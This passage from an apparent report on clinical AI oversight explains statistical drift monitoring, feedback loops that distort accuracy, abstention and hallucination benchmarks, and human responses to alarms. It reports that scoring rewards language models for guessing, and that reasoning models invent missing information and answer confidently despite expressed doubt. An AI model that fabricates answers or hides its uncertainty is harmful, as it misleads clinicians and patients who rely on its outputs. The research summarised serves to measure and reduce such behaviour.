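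*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 383.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 0.03 is the rise in the error rate. In 383 cases, the hospital would expect about 19 errors at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and it would raise an alarm at 27 or more. If it learns the outcomes of 100 cases a month, the test takes nearly four months. By then, at the new rate, the system would have made 11 or 12 more errors than at the old one.

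The number of cases required depends mostly on the size of the rise. Detecting an increase in the error rate from 5% to 10% takes about 150 cases, or six weeks, while detecting an increase to 6% takes about 3,100, or more than two and a half years. Declines that affect only some patients also take a long time to detect. If the error rate rises to 8% in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, collecting the 383 cases needed to detect the rise takes more than three years.

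These figures apply when the hospital knows the old rate exactly. If it must estimate that rate from a sample taken at release, it needs about 830 cases from each period.

### Looking more than once

A hospital is unlikely to wait four months before looking at the results. If it runs a test on each month's new cases, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no real change is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

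One solution is to divide the 5% among the tests, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does for a fixed schedule of checks. With 12 checks, each may have a 0.42% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the total chance within 5%. The stricter standard makes each test less sensitive, so a single test needs about 720 cases instead of 383 to detect the rise from 5% to 8%. The 5% limit on false alarms also covers only the planned checks, so a hospital that keeps the system for a second year needs a new plan.

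Factories have long used control charts to deal with the same problem. On a Shewhart chart, each measurement is a point, and an alarm goes off if a point falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the normal level. A stable process crosses those limits by chance 0.27% of the time. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, that means one false alarm every 370 points on average. This average run length replaces the 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary test, because a chart that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm.

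A Shewhart chart considers each point alone, so it can miss a long series of slightly bad months. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, credits it to Page in 1954 and describes it as a running total of deviations from the target, with an alarm when the total becomes too large. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives the average number of samples before each chart raises an alarm:

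| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so a hospital that wants to catch both a gradual decline and a sudden software fault has reason to run both charts. The delays are counted in samples, so if each sample is a month's error rate, the CUSUM needs more than ten months to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

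Updating the total after every case avoids that wait. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, each error adds 0.47 to the total (the logarithm of 0.08/0.05), and each correct output subtracts 0.032 (from the logarithm of 0.92/0.95). The total never goes below zero. At an error rate of 5%, the subtractions outweigh the additions by 0.7 per 100 cases, so the total stays near zero. At 8%, it climbs by about 0.8 per 100 cases until it reaches the alarm level. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection.

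Sequential tests can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A common way to build one is to imagine a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 after each error and by 0.968 after each correct output. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever turns 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the stake after every case, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the error rate is 8% from the start, the alarm takes about 400 cases on average, close to the 383 needed for the single test.

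The weakness of this test is that good performance delays a later alarm. While the error rate is 5%, the stake typically halves every 100 cases, so after a good year of 1,200 cases it will be less than 1/4,000. If the rate then rises to 8%, the stake will take about 1,400 cases to reach 20. A CUSUM adds the logarithms of the same multipliers (0.47 for 1.6 and −0.032 for 0.968) but discards the good record by never letting the total fall below zero. It detects the late decline sooner, but will eventually raise a false alarm even if the error rate stays at 5%.

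*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) argues that several popular drift detectors offer neither kind of control over false alarms when they run continuously. ADWIN, for instance, limits the chance of a false alarm within one window of data, but not across the growing number of windows. The paper proposes PITMonitor, which watches a model's calibration and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without needing a clean baseline period.

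Dependence between cases can break such guarantees. An influenza outbreak or a faulty scanner may cause 20 errors in a row, and a test that counts them as 20 independent pieces of evidence will raise an alarm too easily. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this problem in models that adjust themselves while in use. The scores that a monitor checks can be dependent because the model's forecast errors are, and the model's adjustments can strengthen this dependence.

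### What to watch while outcomes are missing

A hospital that has to wait months for outcomes can still monitor the system's inputs, its outputs and how often staff override it. It can compare this month's patients' ages and laboratory results with those from the test period, count how many patients trigger an alert, and record how many alerts staff dismiss.

A change in any of these may be harmless. With 100,000 patients in each period and a standard deviation in age of 20 years, a three-month difference in average age is statistically significant but would hardly affect most predictions. A rise in alerts may mean that the model has gone wrong or that the patients are sicker, and in 2020 it was unclear which was true for the Epic sepsis model. More overrides could mean worse advice, new staff or alarm fatigue, and fewer could mean better advice or staff who have stopped checking it. Conversely,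 concept drift may leave the inputs and outputs unchanged.

Some newer tests therefore ignore harmless changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a model's error rises too far above its level before release. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues on practical grounds that harmless shifts should not set off costly interventions. Testing for harm still requires some information about errors. *The Premise Is the Problem* cites one method that gets this information from a second model trained to estimate errors and another that uses a small number of true outcomes. The second model may also fail when the patients change, making its estimates unreliable.

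Text is harder to monitor than ages or laboratory results because it can change in so many ways. If the hospital chooses a measure in advance, it may choose the wrong one. If it chooses after looking at the data, an ordinary test no longer controls false alarms. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) addresses this by using the betting approach and continually updating the estimated direction of the change. On three real datasets, including one from an AI scribe used in a clinic, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. They hold to that level only approximately, and more closely when they have more cases from before the change. The monitors detect only that the text has changed, so someone still has to decide whether the notes have become worse.

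### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Even complete outcome records can be misleading if the system's warnings have changed the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 ward patients for septic shock, and 40 of them would develop it under ordinary care. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records show 100 alerts and 10 cases of shock, so the positive predictive value appears to be 10% when it is 40%. If a better treatment prevented 36 cases, the apparent value would fall to 4%.

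*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) gave this problem its usual name. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that clinicians may lose trust in a useful model as a result. It recommends recording how consistently staff follow the model's advice. If staff nearly always act on the alerts, an apparent loss of accuracy could be a sign that the model is working.

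Retraining the model on the new records can make matters worse. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, in a system where a higher score leads to more treatment. Repeated retraining could settle on a score of 30%. The patient would then get milder treatment and have a 30% risk, so the score would match the records even though the patient needed the full treatment.

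Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it now treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model gives a poor prognosis to patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. These patients die sooner without treatment, as the model predicted. The gap in survival between them and the treated patients widens, so the model ranks patients by survival more accurately than before.

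Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in the c-statistic means when the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Treatment before the model | Patients treated with the model | If the c-statistic rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
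| No one | Those likely to have a good outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those likely to have a good outcome | Harm | Benefit |

Few real treatment policies are that simple, so a hospital can't use the table to diagnose its own model. But the table does show that a rule such as "switch the model off if the c-statistic falls" is wrong in half the cases. Relying on calibration is no safer. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was well calibrated both before and after release was useless for treatment decisions, because using it changed no outcomes.

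### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to judge the model only on patients who did not get the extra treatment, since it could not have altered their outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) built a CUSUM to do this. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so their average error rate does not reliably indicate the error rate for other patients. The method instead checks calibration, comparing predicted and actual risk among patients with similar predictions.

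It works if either of two conditions holds. The first is that staff do not choose whom to treat using signs of risk that are missing from the records. A nurse who calls for treatment because a patient's skin looks grey breaks this condition. The second condition allows such choices, provided the resulting bias stays constant over time. It fails if the nurse begins to doubt the model and relies more on what she sees. In the worst simulated case, staff changed their habits at the moment the model declined, and the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

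Trust in the model can also slow detection. In one set of simulations, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When the decline was concentrated among the highest-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting staff, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the decline also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference. Feng and colleagues also ran the monitor on real records for a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the monitor raised an alarm for a version of the calculator that was not updated, while a version they retrained continually stayed calibrated.

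Causal adjustment, a second remedy, tries to estimate what would have happened to all the patients without treatment. If staff leave one in ten high-risk patients untreated, each of those patients counts ten times. The hospital first needs a period of observation to learn how staff decide whom to treat. The method fails if staff treat every high-risk patient, because no untreated ones are left to count. This is more likely to happen when the model is more accurate.

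In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared such methods in simulations of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could respond to a high predicted risk by booking a follow-up appointment. A monitor with no adjustment was the fastest to detect a decline in the model's performance when it affected all patients, partly because the positive predictive value had already appeared to drop when the model went into use. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

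The most powerful adjusted method checked whether predictions were over-confident in any group of patients. It needs no weights, but its result is harder to interpret because the alarm may concern a very small group or a fault that the model had from the start. Feng and colleagues also tested assigning the appointments partly at random. This sped up detection when the decline concerned outcomes with an appointment, but slowed it when the decline concerned outcomes without one. Because randomisation leaves some patients' care to chance, a hospital would want to know that it helps before adopting it.

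Withholding the model's scores or alarms from a random group is simpler to analyse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) notes that this resembles a clinical trial, but that patients in the group lose any benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of ASPRE, which scores the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in this group would receive the usual care without a score, and the hospital would use their results to update the model, but some who would have benefited from aspirin might not get it.

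Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that giving everyone a score can be less ethical than withholding some, since an outdated or badly retrained score harms the whole population. The group without scores has to be large enough for the updated score to be accurate, but making it any larger leaves more women than necessary without a score. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the total harm under their approach can be kept from growing faster than *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N* people. In a population eight times as large, total harm would be about four times as high, or half as much per person. The argument is about total harm, and it leaves open whether a woman should have to consent to going without a score, at some risk to herself, for the benefit of later patients.

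In shadow mode, nobody sees the model's outputs, so its predictions can be compared with outcomes it has not influenced. No patient benefits from the model during that time, and once staff start to see the alerts, the model can influence the outcomes. If a new version is tested in shadow mode while staff still follow the old one, the feedback problem remains, because the old version's alerts affect the outcomes.

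Balcarcel and colleagues prefer to evaluate models by randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use them or not. Such a trial measures the effect on patients directly, but it can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. They also describe models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These avoid much of the feedback problem, but are ideally built with data from randomised trials. If they are built with ordinary records instead, they depend on the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

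### The case for statistically valid monitoring

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests and state the tests' error rates in advance. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. If a hospital states the false-alarm rate and power of its tests, a regulator or another hospital can judge its monitoring plan before anything goes wrong. For example, the calculation for a rise from 5% to 8% shows that a hospital learns very little if it checks 50 cases a year and finds no problem.

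The proposal has two stages. The first compares data from before and after release to see if the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them has changed. If so, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated margin, or below a fixed minimum. The margin matters because, with enough cases, even a trivial decline is statistically significant. A further test checks which predictions were right and for which patients, so it can detect a decline in one group even when the average is stable. The hospital would then collect more outcomes from the affected group and recalibrate the model.

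Because outcomes are scarce, Dolin and colleagues suggest using stand-ins, such as billing codes or readmission within 30 days instead of 90, although these can be inaccurate or become less reliable over time. They also suggest choosing cases to check by how informative they are likely to be, which can increase a test's power for the same number of outcomes.

Dolin and colleagues reject three alternatives. Continually learning models need frequent outcomes and are hard to audit. Bayesian methods for finding when a change occurred depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Monitors based on conformal prediction assume that cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which they call fragile in health care. But their own tests assume that cases within each period are independent and come from a single distribution, a stronger condition still.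 An outbreak in the middle of a period would violate both assumptions.

The paper covers only predictive models, not generative ones such as the AI scribe. It also lacks a full causal analysis, so its tests can show that a measured figure has changed but not why. In the septic shock example, a formal test of positive predictive value would only confirm the apparent fall.

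## Tests of whether AI systems recognise what they cannot answer

An abstention rule needs a signal that separates the cases a system will get right from those it will get wrong. This signal can come from the input, disagreement among several models, variation among repeated answers, or a language model's written statement that it is unsure. Most of the tests below use medical scans or language models, the systems behind chatbots.

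### Unusual inputs

The simplest check is to test the quality of the input. Before running a model, software can look for missing values, impossible temperatures or a blurred scan. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) point out in a Stanford University policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that flawed data and poor images can undermine a model, so measuring its uncertainty is only one part of overseeing it.

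An input of good quality can still be unlike the training data. Suppose a model's training data include patients' heights and weights, which have a correlation of 0.6. One new patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both. Another is just as tall but 1.5 standard deviations below average in weight. Neither has an unusual height or weight, but the second patient's combination is rare. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

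*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²),

where *a* and *b* are the patient's height and weight in standard deviations from the average, and *r* is the correlation. It puts the first patient at a distance of 1.7 and the second at 3.4. If the measurements follow bell curves, 99% of the training patients are within 3.0, so a cutoff there would flag the second patient and about 1% of ordinary ones. For images and text, software can apply the same idea to the numbers that a neural network computes internally.

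### Disagreement among models

Hospitals usually can't see the internal numbers of the commercial products they buy, but they can run other models on the same scan and compare the results. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Stanford brief, tested this approach on software for detecting bleeding inside the skull. The main product tested was cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and gave a yes-or-no result for each head scan.

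The researchers trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 public scans. Each network also gives a yes or no, and the number that agree with the product determines how much confidence the radiologist should have in its result:

| Product's result | More confidence than usual | About the same | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
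| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The product was wrong on 592 scans, and at least one network disagreed with it on 454 (77%) of these. At least one network also disagreed on 848 of the 2,327 scans that the product got right. If every disagreement raised an alarm, radiologists would have to recheck 45% of all scans, and about a third of the alarms would be correct.

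The remaining 138 errors are more worrying, because all five networks agreed with the product, which would have made the radiologist more confident than usual in a wrong result. The published counts imply that 117 of them were missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues found that these 138 scans mostly showed very subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled it. If five networks each made errors on 20% of scans, independently of the product and of each other, all five would share about one in 3,000 of the product's errors. In the test they shared almost one in four, so their different designs did not give them different weaknesses, at least on the hardest scans.

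The stricter thresholds in the table produce fewer alarms. In the test set, 45% of scans showed a bleed, compared with about 17% in the hospital's recent practice, so the researchers resampled the scans to estimate the results at lower bleed rates. The gain is the relative increase in accuracy if radiologists review every low-confidence result, and a false alarm is a review of a result that was already right.

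| Patients with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: gain | False alarms | Product reports no bleed: gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The brief concludes that when bleeds are rare, false alarms often outweigh the benefit of checking "no bleed" results. That comparison gives a needless review the same weight as a missed bleed. In the bottom row, radiologists would do roughly three or four needless reviews for each missed bleed they found, which many hospitals might accept. However, the gains assume that radiologists correct every error they review, which the study did not test. Fang and colleagues also report that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, and that each new task requires its own labelled scans.

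### Variation among repeated answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer looked confident, but the differences between them showed that the model was guessing. Such plausible false statements are called hallucinations.

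Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced it to a wide audience in 2024 with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Software asks the question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "3 grams a day" and "no more than 3 g daily" count as the same answer. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* × ln *p* over the groups.

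Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the highest safe dose of a drug. Five answers mean 3 grams, three mean 4 grams and two mean 2 grams. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0, and if they all differed, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. A hospital could have the model abstain above a chosen level. But a model that learned the wrong dose in training may repeat it ten times, with an entropy of 0. The method detects inconsistent errors, and it needs ten answers to do so.

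A more recent experiment tested newer models with a check that needs less computation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The test used the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

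| Model | Correct without the check | Wrong without the check | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models, but also some correct ones. It prevented roughly four errors for each correct answer lost with GPT-5, and about two with Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 already abstained on about a third of the questions and gained least. More than a third of the answers it gave were still wrong after the check, so on hard questions two matching answers are weak evidence that the answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models.

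### Confidence stated in words

Asking a model how sure it is takes fewer resources. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports in its review of earlier work that several studies found confidence stated in words to be a poor guide to accuracy, and that it did not carry over well to new kinds of question. But one study found that extra training improved these statements, and another found that larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities with the right prompt.

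Later training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's graphs of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities were well calibrated after it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they prefer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, even when the final answer gives no hint of difficulty. A hospital with access only to the model's text cannot use those internal states to detect unsolvable problems.

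### AbstentionBench

Some questions have no good answer however much a model has learned. If a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test whether models recognise such questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that abstain too readily.

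The unanswerable questions include ones that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, lack necessary information, have an unclear purpose, depend on opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. A caveat, a request for details or a partial answer could count, as well as "I don't know". The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

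The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. For example, versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had about the same average recall.

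Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, with the models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their intermediate steps. Allowing more reasoning usually improved accuracy but reduced abstention further.

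Two pairs of models are a small sample, and all the models in the study are now old, but another of its experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers tested the model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. A carefully written standing instruction increased abstention, and a hospital can try one without retraining the model. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such an instruction fixes the underlying problem.

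### Penalising wrong answers

AbstentionBench mostly concerns questions that nobody could answer as asked. AA-Omniscience covers questions that have an answer the model may not have learned. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law and software. The company Artificial Analysis, where they work, used an automated system to write them from authoritative sources. Models answer without web search, after an instruction to answer only if confident. Their score is

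100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions.

Abstentions and partly correct answers don't change the score. A model that always abstained would score 0, which at the launch in November 2025 would have put it ahead of all but three of the 36 real models. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct and about 31% wrong. GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% right but about 49% wrong, for a score near −10. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but scored about −6 because it abstained more often.

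Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer or got partly right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong.

Few figures are available for 2026 models. The website Live in the Future gives second-hand hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It lists GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, which would mean that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. If these figures are right, GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly, and it was no more likely to abstain on the rest.

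### Whether scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but it can learn a person's birthday only if the training data include it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no errors.

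Developers use further training to reduce errors, but they judge the results largely by benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions reliably. The first abstains on the remaining 400 and scores 60%. The second guesses, gets 40 of them right and scores 64%, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard despite its 360 wrong answers.

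Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. In their 2026 paper, they cite a case from SimpleQA in which OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

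One proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). This scoring scheme expresses Chow's rule as exam marks.

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 9 raises that threshold to 90%. If a wrong answer costs a hospital ten times as much as a referral, the hospital needs the 90% threshold, so a model's rank on AA-Omniscience may not be a good guide for that hospital.

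Kalai and colleagues tried this with the four models and the two-answer check. Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowered every model's score, which gives a developer a reason to leave it out. When the question stated the scoring, the check raised all four scores at every penalty. With no penalty, though, the researchers changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers, so that result does not show that abstaining raises scores under ordinary scoring. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

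### Replies to the argument

Some researchers regard hallucination as unavoidable. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that no model of finite size can be right about every computable function. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could look up a fixed list of facts, do arithmetic and say "I don't know" to everything else. That program would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a chatbot. The theory shows that no model can always answer correctly, but it does not establish how often a model must abstain to be reliable.

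A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader notices the errors. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about incentives but warns that such graders favour longer answers and may accept false ones that are fluently written. A developer who used such a grader to train a model could be rewarding it for errors that sound convincing.

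None of these studies shows that new scoring would produce more reliable models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The 2026 experiment shows which method would score best under different rules, but the researchers did not train a model on the new scores. Abstention fell during the stage of Tülu 3's training that rewarded correct answers, which supports the researchers' account. The signals of unsolvability inside reasoning models also support it, because they suggest that training suppresses doubt the model could express.

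The negative scores at high penalties are harder to explain by incentives alone, because the models had been told the scoring and still answered too often. Earlier training may have left them prone to answering, or they may be poor at estimating their own chance of being right. If their estimates are poor, better scoring would reveal the problem but not solve it, and developers would also need better signals of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure a model should be before it answers, so a model that abstains well under a stated penalty may not do so in ordinary use.

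### From prepared questions to live use

The mix of questions in live use differs from that in tests, and abstentions, like alarms, are less often correct when the problem they flag is rare. If a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones, 97% of its abstentions are correct in a test where half the questions are unanswerable, but only 38% are correct in a clinic where 2% of questions are unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models seldom abstained without good reason, but the clinic's staff might think otherwise, because most of the abstentions they saw would be on answerable questions.

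For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis chose questions that only an expert could answer and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard. Models should therefore make fewer errors on everyday questions than on this benchmark, and web search may reduce errors further. Memorisation can make a benchmark understate errors. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* warns that if benchmark questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorised answers, and the model may hallucinate often on new questions.

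Benchmarks also leave out much of what people ask. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that many benchmarks draw on news and Wikipedia, use mostly English, and label an answer only as hallucinated or not. Under that labelling, a wrong date in a patient leaflet counts as much as a wrong dose. To learn how often a model gives dangerous answers to its own patients, a clinic has to check a sample of real conversations, including those in which the model expressed no doubt.

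## Experiments on how people respond to alarms and stated uncertainty

The best threshold for an alarm depends on what people do when it sounds. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, usually by giving people two tasks at once and an imperfect aid for one of them. More recent experiments examine what people do when an AI system gives no answer or indicates that its answer is uncertain.

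### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means not acting when it gives none. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who acts on the warning is complying, and a pilot who leaves the engine alone because no warning has appeared is relying on the system. Similarly, a nurse relies on a sepsis alert when she spends her time with other patients because it hasn't gone off.

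Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct. For example, when one output in 100 is wrong, 15% of the alarms from the checker described earlier are correct, compared with 99.9% of its silences, so a sensible operator would doubt its alarms but trust its silences. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), found that people did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its information was valid.

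### False alarms and misses

If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring whether a gauge's reading had left its permitted range. The range changed every 30 seconds, so checking it took some mental arithmetic.

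One group had no aid. The others had a voice alarm that either was perfect, gave false alarms but never missed a failure, or missed failures but never gave a false alarm. Each imperfect alarm was right in 60% of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect alarm | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms | – | 40 | 72 | 8 |
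| Share of alarms that were correct | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silences that were correct | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings, in standard deviations | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students who received false alarms were slower and less accurate than those with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the correct alarms but took 1.69 seconds to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. The perfect-alarm group took 0.41 seconds. Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose alarm missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded.

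False alarms also reduced reliance, which is harder to explain. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Instead, their joystick control was worse even before any alarm, with an average error of 243, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect alarm and 131 in the group with no alarm. Students whose alarm missed failures had an average error of 182, but the difference from 243 could be due to chance.

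Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system. Students may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm, which would have been reasonable because the alarm sounded in nine out of ten trials. If so, it didn't make them any faster.

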